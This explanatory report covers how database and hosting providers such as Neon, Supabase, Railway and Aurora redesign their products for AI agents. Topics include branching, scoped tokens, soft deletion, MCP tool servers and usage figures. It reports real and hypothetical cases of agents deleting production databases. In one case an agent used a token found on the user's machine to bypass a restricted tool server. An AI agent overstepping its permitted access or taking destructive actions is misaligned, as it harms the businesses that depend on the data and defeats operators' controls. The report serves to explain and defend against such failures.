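# How database and infrastructure providers are redesigning their products for AI agents

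## Databases, their providers and agents as users

Companies that run databases and servers for others are changing their products to suit AI agents, a new kind of user. An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a database connection. Agents now start a large share of the new databases on some platforms, and a few agents have deleted databases that businesses depended on. Providers have responded with cheap copies of databases, disposable databases, credentials that grant less access, and deletions that customers can undo.

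### Hosted databases and Postgres

A database is a program that stores information in an organised form and answers requests to read or change it. An online shop keeps records of its customers, orders and stock in a database, and nearly every click on the site reads from it or writes to it. The provider of a hosted database runs it on its own servers, installs updates, keeps backup copies and restarts it after a failure. The customer connects over the internet.

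Postgres (short for PostgreSQL) is the database mentioned most often in connection with agents. It is free and open-source, and it stores data in tables that programs query in a language called SQL. According to its developers, it originated in a project at the University of California at Berkeley in 1986. Datadog's *State of Postgres* (2026), which analysed databases belonging to the monitoring company's customers, found that 60% of organisations ran at least one Postgres database in production in May 2026, up from 54% in July 2024. AI coding assistants overwhelmingly pick Postgres when they set up a new application.

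Datadog also found that customers of hosted databases mostly keep the provider's default settings. Postgres can cut off a program that starts a group of changes and leaves it unfinished. Amazon's cloud turns this timeout on by default, and 99% of the Postgres databases there have it on. The share is 33% on Microsoft's cloud and 11% on Google's, compared with 57% among databases that organisations run themselves. The timeout does not prevent deletion, but the pattern suggests that a safeguard will protect relatively few customers if they have to find it and turn it on themselves.

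Developers normally keep at least two versions of a system. Production is the live version that customers depend on. Staging is a separate copy, kept as close to production as possible, for testing changes. The people who work there know which is which, but the software may not show the difference. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the blog of the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab attributes much of the trouble with agents to this. The same delete command works on both versions, and an agent may be mistaken about which one it is about to change.

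### Control plane and data plane

A provider's customers create, change and delete whole databases and servers through an interface called the control plane. They read and write the data inside them through a connection called the data plane. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets of data and the control plane distributes the rules for moving them.

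The distinction between data-plane and control-plane actions matters when an agent deletes data. An agent connected to a shop's database can send the SQL command `DELETE FROM orders`, which removes every row from the orders table. This is a data-plane action. The database keeps running, the other tables don't change, and Postgres rejects the command if the connected user lacks permission to delete. An agent can instead send a `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, through which programs give the provider commands. This control-plane action removes the storage volume, the virtual disk that holds the entire database. Postgres never receives the request, so permissions set inside the database can't block it. Depending on the provider, the backups may be deleted too.

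### Tokens, backups and MCP servers

A token is a secret string that proves to a provider that a request is authorised. The provider checks the token but cannot tell who or what sent it. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API treats an agent's request exactly as it would a deployment script's. The token's scope, the set of resources and operations it allows, limits the damage a request can do. Under the old security rule of least privilege, a user or program should get only the permissions its task needs. A Railway account token gives access to everything in the account, while a project token gives access to one project and can be restricted to a single environment, such as staging. Turso, another provider, lets customers restrict a token by database, table, action and expiry date.

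Backups are copies of a database that the provider or customer keeps in case the original is lost. A snapshot captures the database at one moment and is often stored in the same system as the original, which makes it quick to take and restore. Postgres also supports point-in-time recovery. It writes each change to a log before applying it to the stored tables, so an operator can restore an older copy and replay the log until just before a mistake. Neon (2025) presents snapshots as checkpoints that agents can create and return to. Whether any of these methods can recover lost data depends on where the copies are stored and who can delete them.

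An MCP server offers an agent a fixed list of tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, every application needed custom code to connect to an AI model, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025). The server lists each tool with its name, description and inputs. The model chooses a tool, the program that runs the model (the client) sends the call, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

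The server that Supabase publishes for its own platform mixes the two planes. Its `execute_sql` tool runs whatever SQL the agent writes, while `create_project` and `delete_branch` act on whole databases. The server has tools to create, pause and restore a project but not to delete one. With the default settings, though, an agent could still use `execute_sql` to empty the project's tables.

### The providers

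Eight products come up repeatedly, and they are not all the same sort of thing.

- Neon hosts Postgres on an architecture that separates stored data from the machines that process queries, so that an idle database costs little; Databricks, a data and AI company, agreed to buy it in May 2025, for about $1 billion according to TechTarget's *Databricks adds Postgres database with $1B Neon acquisition*.
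- Supabase gives every project a full Postgres database, along with user logins, file storage and other parts that an application needs, as Supabase's *The Postgres Development Platform* sets out.
- Railway hosts whole applications, with their databases alongside the code.
- Turso runs very large numbers of small databases on SQLite, an engine that keeps a database in a single file; Copplestone (2026), in *Supabase is acquiring Turso*, announced on 2 October that the company would join Supabase.
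- Xata hosts Postgres and specialises in fast copies of a database for development and testing.
- Tiger Data, formerly Timescale, hosts Postgres and made its name with measurements recorded over time.
- Dolt is a SQL database with a version history like that of Git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code.
- Amazon Aurora is the hosted database of Amazon Web Services, compatible with Postgres, and a competitor of Neon in Constellation Research's *Databricks acquires Neon, sees Postgres scaling key to agentic AI*.

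The Turso purchase suggests that Supabase expects demand from agents. Copplestone argues that an agent should be able to create a database as easily as it creates a file, without a dedicated machine for each one, and that Postgres should take over when the application grows.

### Where an action can be stopped or undone

A safeguard can go in any of eight places between a person's request and a permanent loss of data. The agent layer consists of the model, its instructions and the program that runs it. The infrastructure layer consists of the provider's interfaces, credentials, storage and database engine, which act the same way whatever instructions the agent received.

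| Place | What a safeguard there does | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Makes the model inclined to check or refuse before it deletes | Agent |
| Instructions | Give the model written rules about what it may do | Agent |
| Approval prompts | Hold an action until a person agrees to it | Agent |
| Tool server | Leaves dangerous tools off the list, or rejects a call | Infrastructure |
| Token | Covers some resources and operations and no others | Infrastructure |
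| Provider's API | Refuses a request, delays it or makes it reversible | Infrastructure |
| Database engine | Checks the permissions of the connected user | Infrastructure |
| Backups | Bring back data after everything else has failed | Infrastructure |

Providers often run the tool server, and it can enforce limits, but an agent with a command line may be able to bypass it. Abdelwahab writes that because Railway's MCP server has only predefined tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue," but this is true only if the agent has no other route to the API. The agent that deleted a Railway customer's database had found a token on the user's machine and called the API directly.

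### "Clean up staging"

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up staging", meaning that it should delete some old test orders. The agent finds the orders, but it also finds a production storage volume with an uninformative identifier, mistakes it for a leftover and decides to delete it.

A well-trained model might stop here and ask what the volume is for. Many usually would, but the developer can't be sure in advance that this model will do so this time.

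Instructions could help. In its documentation, Turso warns agents never to remove a database or replace credentials without the user's explicit and unambiguous confirmation. But the agent still has to decide whether "clean up staging" counts as confirmation, so the safeguard depends on the same judgement that has just failed.

Tools on an MCP server can carry labels, for example that a tool only reads or that it may destroy something, and the client can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. The protocol's maintainers, in a post for Model Context Protocol (2026), describe a nearly identical request, in which a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the client lists what will be deleted before anything happens. This works well for files, but the prompt for a volume may show little more than a string of letters and digits, and a developer who expects deletions will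 probably approve it. The maintainers also say that the labels are hints and enforce nothing, since a server can describe a destructive tool as harmless. They add that developers who build autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tools, requires ("must") that servers implement proper access controls but only recommends ("should") that a person always be able to deny a call.

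If the agent works through a tool server restricted to the staging project, it cannot reach the production volume. Supabase's server offers this restriction and a read-only mode. Read-only mode turns off every tool that makes changes and runs SQL as a Postgres user without write permission, so the database engine also enforces the limit. It would also have prevented the deletion that the developer actually wanted, which may be one reason people leave such modes off. The code-hosting company GitHub offers a read-only mode for its tools, and the Model Context Protocol's maintainers say about 17% of users enable it.

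An agent that bypasses the tool server still needs a token. A token limited to staging won't give it access to the production volume, even if the agent misidentifies that volume, but an account-wide token will.

The provider's API then receives a valid request to delete a volume. Railway's API used to carry out `volumeDelete` immediately and permanently, although customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API. In this approach, called soft deletion, the provider marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set period.

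The database engine was not involved because the request went through the control plane. If the agent had deleted orders with SQL, Postgres would have checked the user's permissions. Row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may read or change, could have limited the loss further. So the route an agent takes determines which of the eight places it encounters.

The developer can then recover the data only from backups. If those survived, the developer gets back everything up to the last copy but loses whatever customers did afterwards. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, even for customers who never set up their own backups.

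The token and the safeguards below it in this sequence work the same way whatever "clean up" meant. That makes them dependable, but it also means they don't distinguish intended actions from mistaken ones. For example, a token limited to staging still lets an agent delete the wrong staging table.

### The question and the evidence

Containment means limiting what an agent can reach, change or permanently destroy, whatever it decides to do. The central question is whether containment is moving out of the agent and into the infrastructure beneath it. A new product "for agents" doesn't by itself show that this is happening. Railway, for instance, now offers both the 48-hour window and a set of "skills", texts that explain how the platform works and what an agent should check before it acts. The skills may well prevent mistakes, but only the window helps when an agent hasn't read them or has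 misunderstood them.

The evidence on this question is uneven. Providers' own figures show how fast agents are creating databases, but these companies profit from appearing to grow, and each decides for itself what counts as an agent's database. Product documentation describes what a feature should do, but not how many customers turn it on or whether it works in difficult conditions. Benchmarks measure speed and cost under a load the tester chose, which may differ greatly from a real agent's work. Security tests can prove that an attack is possible, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that a system is safe, because a better attack may exist. Incident reports are the only direct record of real losses and recoveries, but they cover only cases that somebody made public, often somebody with blame to avoid, so they can't show how frequent such incidents are. A controlled experiment can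 isolate the effect of one safeguard by varying it while holding the rest fixed, but only for the models and tasks its designers picked. Theoretical arguments can show that a kind of safeguard must fail, or must work, under stated assumptions, but real systems may not meet those assumptions.

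## What usage figures and surveys show

The most quoted figures about agents and databases come from Supabase and Databricks, which owns Neon. Both companies published them mostly while raising money, buying a company or launching a product. It seems safe to conclude that agents and other AI tools create most of the new databases on these platforms. It is much less clear how many of those databases are still in use a week later, or how many customers turn on the features that would protect them.

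### Figures from 2025

In April 2025 Supabase raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that two million developers were managing more than 3.5 million databases on the platform. Supabase's chief executive, Paul Copplestone, told the magazine that the sign-up rate had doubled in three months because of vibe coding, in which a person describes an app in ordinary language and an AI tool writes the code.

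Databricks agreed to buy Neon the following month. *Databricks + Neon*, the announcement by Ghodsi, Tavakoli-Shiraji and colleagues, said that agents had created 30% of the databases on Neon around the time it opened for general use in 2024, and that their share had since risen to over 80%. Databricks' press release (2025) attributed the later figure to "internal telemetry", meaning usage records collected by the company's own systems. Outsiders can't check those records, and the growth of agents was part of Databricks' case for the purchase.

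Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (January 2026) has a longer series. Agents created 0.1% of new Neon databases in October 2023 and 80% in October 2025, and their share of new branches (isolated, writable copies of a database) rose from 0.1% to 97%. In October 2024, the shares were 27% for databases and 18% for branches. Both are below the 30% in the purchase announcement, so the two publications probably cover different periods or count differently. Agents' share of new databases had already passed 80% by May 2025, so most of the rise took place within about seven months and the share then stayed roughly level, which the yearly figures don't show.

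*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), a paper from researchers at the University of California at Berkeley, reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than people and performed 50 times more rollbacks, which discard changes and restore an earlier state. The paper cites only Neon's website for these figures, and co-author Matei Zaharia also signed the purchase announcement, so it offers little independent confirmation.

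It isn't clear from the paper whether these figures are totals or averages per user. They seem more likely to be totals, because agents would then have made about 95% of branches, close to the 97% that Databricks later published. Agents also created four times as many databases as people did, so they made roughly five times as many branches per database. They rolled back about two and a half times as often per branch.

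Most rollbacks at Neon may be attempts that didn't work out rather than recoveries from accidents. Liu and colleagues argue that agents work by trying many alternatives and discarding most of them. When the researchers gave two small language models a standard set of database questions, success rates rose by between 14% and 70% as the models made more attempts.

### Figures from 2026

In March 2026, Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin reported in *How agentic software development will change databases* that agents create roughly four times as many databases as people on Lakebase, the hosted Postgres service that Databricks built on Neon's technology. That puts the agents' share at about 80%, almost unchanged from ten months earlier, though the number of databases may have grown enormously in that time.

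Supabase announced a $500 million funding round on 4 June, at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money. In its post about the round, Supabase (2026) wrote that database launches had grown 600% in a year and that "some sort of AI tool" launched more than 60% of new databases. In the press release, Supabase's *Announcing Multigres to scale Postgres for the largest workloads on the planet* (2026), Copplestone credits agents with launching most new databases and names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the largest contributor since January. This is a stronger claim, since an AI tool need not be an agent.

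On 4 August Copplestone wrote on X that Supabase was creating more than a million new Postgres databases a week, not counting read replicas (read-only copies). Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week* puts this at more than 140,000 a day. Less than two weeks later, Databricks (2026) announced that Lakebase was handling 12 million "database launches" a day. That is over 80 times Supabase's figure, although Databricks says its customers number in the thousands. The two companies are probably not counting the same thing. Lakebase shuts down the machine behind an idle database and restarts it when a request arrives, and Databricks may be counting each restart as a launch.

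Copplestone repeated the million-a-week figure on 2 October, the day Supabase announced another $150 million of funding (Deutscher, 2026, *Database startup Supabase raises $150M, acquires Turso*). At a million new databases a week, the company creates more in four weeks than it had in total in April 2025.

*Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports from a conference that agents create about 60% of new Supabase databases. This is the newest figure, from December, and it is no higher than in June.

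### How a provider recognises an agent

A token doesn't show who sent a request, so the provider has to guess from the account that owns the token, the name the calling program reports, or whether the request came through an MCP server. Each of these clues can mislead. For example, Claude Code can run the same command-line program that a developer would, and its request may then look like the developer's own.

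Arkolith reports that Copplestone replied to the August post, writing that exact attribution is hard to define but that databases people launch or develop by hand are "converging on zero". Supabase's own numbers don't show this. Suppose people launched all of the platform's databases a year before the June announcement, at 100 a day. Growth of 600% would bring the total to 700 a day. If AI tools launched 60% of those, people launched the other 280, nearly three times as many as before.

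The 60% may leave out many databases in which an AI tool played a large part, for example when a developer clicks a button to create the database and an agent then builds everything inside it. That would make the true share higher than Supabase reports. It is also possible that people really are launching far more databases by hand, but this seems less likely.

Neon's figure could be wrong in the opposite direction. CRN's *Databricks $1B Neon Buy To Build World’s ‘Best Postgres’ Tech, CEOs Explain* quotes a statement by Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, that describes four out of five Neon databases as "spun up by code, not humans". That is a much looser test, because deployment scripts are also code, and companies used them long before agents existed. An app-building platform may also create a database by a fixed rule whenever a customer starts a project, without a model making any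 decision. The methodology section of *State of AI Agents* doesn't define an agent-created database, so readers can't tell how many of these cases the 80% includes.

These problems make comparisons between the companies nearly useless. Neon's 80% and Supabase's 60% may reflect different customers, different definitions or both. The direction of change within each company is more reliable, because a change of definition can't easily explain a jump from 0.1% to 80%.

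### How long the databases last

A launch shows that a database was requested, but not whether anyone went on to use it. Arkolith says the question would be settled by knowing how many databases are still active after 7 or 30 days, how many become paid projects, and how often incidents occur as automatic builders create more databases. Supabase's funding announcements include none of these figures.

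Pandis and colleagues found that for about half of the applications that agents build on Lakebase, the database's compute (the machine that processes queries) lasts less than ten seconds. The data can remain after the compute shuts down, and a small tool that somebody opens once a month might run for a few seconds at a time for years. Still, such short lifetimes fit the idea that many of these databases are experiments. Harold Giménez, Supabase's vice president of product and technology, similarly told Knight's colleagues that agents launch quick, disposable workloads and may abandon them.

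Asplund, in *Supabase at $170M/year growing 221% YoY*, estimates that Supabase's annual revenue had reached $170 million by May 2026, a little over three times the level of a year earlier. Database launches had grown about sevenfold. If both numbers are roughly right, Supabase earns less than half as much per new database as it did a year earlier. Many of the additional databases being free and short-lived would explain the drop, although discounts for large platforms could also lower the average.

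Most of the million databases launched each week probably hold little of value, so the number of launches is a poor guide to the number of businesses at risk. But the few that matter are hard to identify in advance because, as Pandis and colleagues point out, neither developers nor agents can predict which small application will suddenly attract heavy traffic. A customer is unlikely to set up careful permissions for a test that should last ten seconds, and if that test becomes a real product, it may keep its original settings.

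### Who picks the database

Agents create most of Neon's databases, but they don't necessarily choose Neon themselves. Amplifying's *Neon* summarises tests of which tools Claude Code picks when it runs on three Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Among 125 responses with an identifiable choice of database, PostgreSQL was the first pick in 73 (58%), Supabase in 30 (24%) and SQLite in 20 (16%). Neon was never the first pick, though nine responses listed it as an alternative. In July 2026 Amplifying published an edition that tested a newer model, Claude Fable 5. PostgreSQL was again the most common first pick, at 53%, and no response picked Neon first or listed it as an alternative.

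The comparison is a little unfair to Neon, because PostgreSQL is a database engine and Neon is a company that hosts it. A developer who accepts the suggestion to use PostgreSQL still has to run it somewhere, and might well do so on Neon. The tests also cover only Claude Code, and other companies' agents may make different suggestions. Even so, a product that agents rarely suggest by name must be getting its agent-created databases in some other way.

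App-building platforms are the obvious candidate. Neon advertises "infra for app-generation agents like Replit & v0" in the menu accompanying *What's new with the Neon backend* (Soto, 2026). Replit and v0 both turn a written description into a working app. Cortright (2026) explains in *Databricks Integration is Now Available with Replit* that, for companies using the two products together, Replit's agent automatically creates a Lakebase database when an app is ready to go live. A provider would presumably count that database as agent-created because the agent sends the request, but Replit and Databricks chose Lakebase when they built the integration.

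Coding agents and platforms both matter at Supabase. Claude Code is its largest contributor, and Amplifying found that Claude Code often chooses Supabase, particularly for web apps that need user logins and file storage as well as a database. According to the June press release, Supabase's product for platforms serves most of the leading AI app builders, and its customer numbers grew 370% in six months. But Asplund recalls that two platforms, Bolt.new and Lovable, launched their own databases, which threatened Supabase's place as the usual choice.

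Who makes this choice matters a great deal for containment, because a platform that creates databases for its users may also decide what access its agent gets and whether the agent tests changes on a copy. One engineering team can protect or expose a very large number of databases, and the person who asked for the app may never see the settings. The Replit integration sensibly creates a separate preview environment by default, which keeps test data apart from live business data.

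### Whether customers use the safeguards

Branches are the one protective feature that agents clearly use on a large scale. An agent that ruins a branch leaves the original database intact. But the 97% figure is a share of branches, not of databases, so most of the databases that agents create could still have no branches. Pandis and colleagues report an average of about ten branches per Lakebase project and some chains of branches more than 500 deep, so a few very heavy users may account for much of the average. An agent working on a branch can still damage production if it also has a token for production.

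There is less evidence about read-only mode. Supabase's review of 2025 lists `execute_sql` as the most used tool on its MCP server, followed by `apply_migration`, which changes the structure of a database. Read-only mode would disable `apply_migration`, so many users must be connecting with permission to write. The review doesn't report what share use read-only mode or restricted tokens. The closest measurement is still the 17% of users who enable read-only mode on GitHub's server, which is a different product used for different work.

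The same review found that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude Code together account for half of all users of Supabase's server. The approval prompts those users see before a risky action depend on how these two products are designed.

Databricks's figures on what it calls AI governance are too broad to help much. *State of AI Agents* reports that use of AI Gateway, the company's product for governing AI, grew sevenfold in the nine months after January 2025, but doesn't give the starting level. Companies with governance tools also put 12 times more AI projects into production. That might be because governance helps, as Databricks argues, or because large and experienced companies do more of both. The company also cites a 2024 survey by Economist Impact, a research business, in which 40% of respondents considered their organisation's AI governance insufficient. Databricks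 gives no sample size, and the survey concerned AI systems in general, not database permissions.

Vendors describe customers as slow to add restrictions. Wiley of Databricks told SiliconANGLE (2026) that governance tends to follow initial adoption, once organisations have built enough to become nervous. In the interview Knight reported, Kris Talajic, who heads Supabase's sales in the Americas, said security chiefs want to keep innovation going without limiting the tools their staff can use. Both companies sell governance features, but the two accounts fit with Datadog's finding that customers mostly keep the provider's default settings.

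Providers don't always change those settings to add protection. According to Arkolith, Supabase stopped logging each new database connection by default in July 2026, both for new projects and for existing ones on its Free and Pro plans. The change was meant to reduce clutter in the logs. After a deletion, connection logs can help an investigator work out which program was connected, though they can't prevent the deletion itself.

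The most useful missing figure is how many teams leave broad tokens where an agent can read them. In the Railway incident, the token was on the user's machine. Supabase's June announcements and the March post by Pandis and colleagues don't give this figure or the share of tokens that customers restrict to a single project. Readers can't tell from their counts of new databases whether the Railway customer's setup was typical.

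## How database branching works

A branch lets an agent make mistakes on a database that nobody depends on. Duplicating a large database used to be so slow and expensive that a whole development team often shared one staging copy. Providers can now give every agent its own copy, mainly because of a storage method called copy-on-write. But somebody has to apply the agent's changes to production before customers can benefit from them, and the branch doesn't protect production from mistakes in those changes.

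### Copy-on-write

Suppose a company has a 100 GB production database and wants to give ten agents a copy each. Full copies would bring total storage to 1,100 GB. With copy-on-write, a new branch contains only pointers to the original's data and takes up almost no space. If each agent then changes 2 GB, the total comes to about 120 GB, ignoring overhead. Creating a branch is also fast because the provider writes a small record instead of copying the data.

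Branching saves less storage as agents change more data. When an agent updates one column in every row of a table, Postgres writes a new version of every row, so the branch stores roughly another copy of that table.

Customers don't always benefit from the saving. Databricks' *Branches* explains that Lakebase bills an expiring branch only for its changes, so a customer who changes 1 GB on a branch of a 100 GB database pays for about 1 GB. Databricks bills a branch with no expiry date for its full size, so ten permanent branches in the example above would cost as much to store as ten separate databases.

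Xata's *The Postgres for agentic workloads* describes a hypothetical company that opens 100 pull requests (proposed changes to its code) a day against a 100 GB database. If each pull request gets a branch that changes 3 GB, the branches add 300 GB of storage, compared with about 10,000 GB for full copies. Xata also assumes that each full copy runs for 24 hours and each branch for five minutes, so the copies use 2,400 hours of computing and the branches use a little over eight. Most of the saving in computing time comes from shutting down idle machines, which a company could also do with full copies.

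### Neon: a branch as a point in the log

Postgres ordinarily keeps a log of changes so it can recover after a crash. In Neon's design, the log is the main record of the database, and the machine that runs Postgres holds no permanent data. According to Neon's *The lakebase architecture*, when a program commits a change, Postgres sends the log entry to several servers called safekeepers. The change counts as saved once enough of them have confirmed it. Another server, the pageserver, later combines the entries with older data and puts the result in cheap long-term storage.

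Log entries are numbered in increasing order, so each number marks a point in time. *Deep dive into Neon storage engine* (Linnakangas, 2023) describes how Neon uses these numbers to read data. Postgres divides its tables into 8 KB pages. When it needs a page it doesn't have locally, it requests the page as of a particular log number. The pageserver finds the last stored image of the page before that point, applies any later log entries up to that number, and returns the result.

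To create a branch, Neon only has to record the parent database and the number of an entry in its log. If an agent branches production at entry 5,000, the branch stores no data of its own at first. When the agent reads a page it hasn't changed, the pageserver returns the parent's version as of entry 5,000, even if production has since reached entry 9,000. The agent's writes go into a separate log for the branch, and neither database receives the other's later changes.

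Rebuilding pages takes time. *BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026), a Columbia University study of database branching, points out that a page missing from local storage may require replaying a long chain of entries, particularly on a branch of a branch. *Lakebase Postgres is built on object storage* (Soto, 2026) reports that the local cache served 99.46% of page accesses across part of Neon's production fleet. That figure is a better guide to busy databases than to an agent's new branch, which starts with an empty cache. Soto lists branches from past points among the typical causes of the rare, slow reads that go to long-term storage.

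Neon has to keep old log entries as long as any branch depends on them, so a forgotten branch can use up storage even if nobody writes to it.

### Xata and Tiger Data: shared blocks beneath Postgres

Xata and Tiger Data share data between branches one level lower, in the storage system that Postgres uses as its disk. The system divides the disk into blocks and keeps an index for each branch showing where its blocks are. A new branch gets an index that points to the parent's blocks. When Postgres changes a block on the branch, the storage system writes the new version somewhere else and updates only that branch's index.

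Postgres needs no modification for this, so existing extensions and tools keep working. But the storage system handles data in blocks and doesn't distinguish tables or rows. Ang and colleagues put the block size at 4 to 64 KB, so a tiny change can force the system to copy much more data than Postgres altered. Each branch also needs its own running Postgres, and starting one takes far longer than creating the index.

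Xata customers can keep their production database hosted elsewhere, maintain a continuously updated clone of it on Xata, and create branches from the clone. This may be the safest arrangement for agents, because an agent whose only credentials are for Xata cannot reach the production database. Xata announces on its home page that it is joining ClickHouse, another database company.

### Dolt: tables in a tree of hashes

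Dolt divides each table into chunks and calculates a hash for each one, a short string computed from the chunk's content. Identical chunks have identical hashes, and a changed chunk will almost certainly have a different one. The chunks are the leaves of a tree. Each node above them lists the hashes of the nodes directly below it, up to a single root that identifies the state of the whole database.

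A branch in Dolt is a name that points to a root. If an agent changes one row, Dolt writes new versions of the chunk that contains the row and of the nodes between that chunk and the root. The branch shares everything else with its parent.

Dolt compares two branches by starting at their roots and working down, skipping any part of the tree where the hashes match. If an agent changed 50 rows in a 100 GB database, Dolt can find them without reading most of the data. It can also merge two branches by comparing each with their common ancestor. If only one branch changed a row, Dolt keeps that change, and if both changed the same value differently, somebody has to resolve the conflict.

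A merge can succeed and still leave the data inconsistent. For example, one agent might mark a product as discontinued while another adds an order for it. The two changes affect different rows, so Dolt reports no conflict, but the shop now has an order it can't fill.

Ang and colleagues write that only Dolt has first-class support for comparing and merging, although their feature table also lists merging for Xata and Tiger Data. But Dolt's reads slow down as branches and changes accumulate.

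### Aurora's preview

Amazon Web Services announced branching for Aurora PostgreSQL as a preview on 2 December 2026. *AWS adapts its Aurora database to the demands of AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) reports that creating a branch takes about a minute and that a cluster (one Aurora installation) can have up to 50 branches by default. Each branch has its own connection address and its own computing capacity, which shrinks to zero when idle. Agents can create branches through AWS's MCP server.

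Aurora already offered copy-on-write clones, though Neon's comparison of its competitors notes that a customer could make up to 15 before the next one became a full copy. Ganapathy Krishnamoorthy, who runs database services at AWS, told Gillin that the new branches differ from other providers' because AWS manages their whole lifecycle automatically, including updates and deletion. Automatic deletion is particularly useful with agents, which may abandon a branch when they finish a task.

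In the preview of Aurora PostgreSQL branching, a branch lasts between one hour and 90 days and has no automatic backups, no standby in another data centre and no guarantee of service, according to 李 (2026) in *亚马逊云科技推出Aurora PostgreSQL 分支，重塑开发测试效率的新利器*, on the Chinese technology site IT168. These limits are fine for a test copy, but an agent could lose valuable work when its branch expires. 李 advises developers to save test results with the pull request, since the branch may be gone by the time somebody investigates a fault.

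### What a Supabase branch copies

By default, a Supabase branch has the production database's schema (its tables, their columns and the rules that apply to them) but none of its data. Supabase's *Branching* explains that Supabase creates a new project, copies settings and server functions into it, and rebuilds the schema by running the saved migrations, which are the scripts that made each earlier change to the schema. If somebody changed the production schema by hand without saving a migration, the branch may not match it.

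Leaving out the data protects customers' privacy, but it makes tests much less informative. Suppose an agent adds a rule that no two customers can have the same email address. The rule works on an empty table, but Postgres will reject it in production if two customers already have the same one.

Developers can fill a branch with invented sample data or a copy of the production data. Supabase's *Branching via the dashboard* describes an "Include data" option that copies the production data. The option requires a paid add-on for point-in-time recovery, and the branch costs more because it needs a larger disk and a machine as powerful as production's.

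### Why transactions and savepoints aren't enough

Postgres already lets a program try changes and undo them. The program opens a transaction, makes its changes, and then either commits or rolls back all of them. A savepoint marks a point inside the transaction, so that the program can undo only what it did afterward.

Ang and colleagues found this approach fast and adequate when an agent tries one thing at a time and discards each attempt. It doesn't work when an agent wants to keep several attempts, because the agent has to roll back the first before trying a second and so can't compare them side by side. Agents also can't build on each other's unfinished work, because Postgres hides uncommitted changes from other connections. This also hinders testing, since an application normally opens its own connections, which would see only the old data.

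Transactions also have no lasting name or location, and Postgres discards the work if the agent's connection drops. A transaction that stays open on production can harm customers. If the agent has altered a table, other queries on that table may have to wait until the transaction finishes. Postgres must also keep old versions of rows while the transaction is open. The timeout that Datadog studied limits this risk.

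Transactions are still useful for applying a finished change to production. Postgres can run most schema changes inside one, so a script that fails halfway leaves the database as it was.

### From a branch to production

Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a shop's customer records. The agent creates a branch, B1, and adds an empty `tier` column to the customer table. It then creates B2 from B1 and fills in the column there based on each customer's past payments. Tests show that almost every customer is in the lowest tier because the thresholds were badly chosen. The agent returns to B1, creates B3 and tries new thresholds. This time the tests pass, so the agent merges B3 into production and deletes the other branches.

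A mistake made before the merge affects only that branch, but merging changes the database that customers are using. For most providers, it also involves much more than the word "merge" suggests.

Lakebase can't merge a branch into its parent. A developer can reset a branch to match its parent, but after a change passes its test on B3, a person or agent must make it again by running a migration on production. That migration runs on newer data than the test did and requires a credential that allows changes to production.

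Supabase automates more of this with a tool that compares the schemas of the branch and production, then writes a migration for the developer to review and apply, as described in *Branching Without Git Is Now The Default* (2026). Branches that agents create through Supabase's MCP server work this way automatically, and Supabase advertises that an AI tool can create a branch, change it and merge it "all without touching git". This is convenient, but many teams rely on a colleague to review pull requests in Git. If the agent has permission to merge, it may do so without anyone else looking at the change.

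The comparison covers the database's structure but not its rows. In the loyalty example, Supabase would add the `tier` column to production, but the values the agent calculated would stay on the branch. The agent would have to fill in the column again for real customers, and an error in that command could overwrite live records, even though the branch passed every test. Netlify, a web hosting company, documents one solution, a way to move selected data from a branch to the live site.

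Deletions are especially risky. Suppose an agent working on an empty Supabase branch removes a column that its new code no longer uses. The branch loses no data, because the column was empty there. In production, the same column may hold ten years of customer notes, but the reviewer sees only one short line in the migration.

A change can also fail because production has changed in the meantime. For example, another developer may have altered the same table. Supabase warns the user when production's schema or functions have changed since the branch was made, but pulling in the new version overwrites the branch's functions. Changing a busy table can also make customers' queries wait, and this won't show up when testing on a branch with no live traffic.

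If a deployment step fails, Supabase skips the steps that depend on it, which limits the damage but doesn't undo earlier steps. If the migration succeeds but the new functions fail to deploy, the site could be running old code on a new schema. 李 recommends keeping the decision to deploy separate from the test result, because passing tests on a branch doesn't make a change ready for production.

### Restoring to an earlier point

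A branch can also help after something has gone wrong in production. In an example from Databricks, somebody drops a table at 10:23. The next day, the team creates a branch of the database as it stood at 10:22 and copies the table back from it. Production keeps running, and the other tables keep the changes made since 10:22, including a day of orders, which would have been lost if the team had restored the whole database to that time.

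Restoring the whole database is sometimes better, for instance when a faulty migration has damaged many tables. Neon can do this without copying data back, because Postgres only has to start reading from an earlier point in the log. The company says this makes a restore fast even for databases of several terabytes.

Providers keep the history for only a set period, so branching can't recover the data if nobody notices a mistake in that time. Linnakangas writes that Neon "eliminates the distinction between active data and backups". That makes recovery easy, but it also keeps the history in the same system as the data, so a request that deletes the entire project might remove both.

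Databricks lets each project have one protected branch. According to Databricks' *Protected branches*, nobody can delete or reset that branch, delete the machine attached to it, or delete the project while the branch exists. None of these rules restricts SQL, so an agent connected to a protected branch could presumably still run `DELETE FROM orders`.

### Emails, payments and other effects

Branches separate stored data, but deleting a branch doesn't reverse what the application did outside the database. If the agent in the loyalty example tests its change on real customer records, and the application emails everyone who moves up a tier, thousands of customers may receive a message about a scheme that doesn't exist yet. A test that charges a card with a live payment key takes real money.

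Supabase deals with part of the problem by replacing mail-server passwords and the secrets used for outside logins with placeholders, so a branch can't send mail through the customer's mail server until somebody enters the real password. However, it also turns on Database Webhooks for every branch. A webhook sends a request to another service when a row changes. If that service is live, a test could trigger a real action there.

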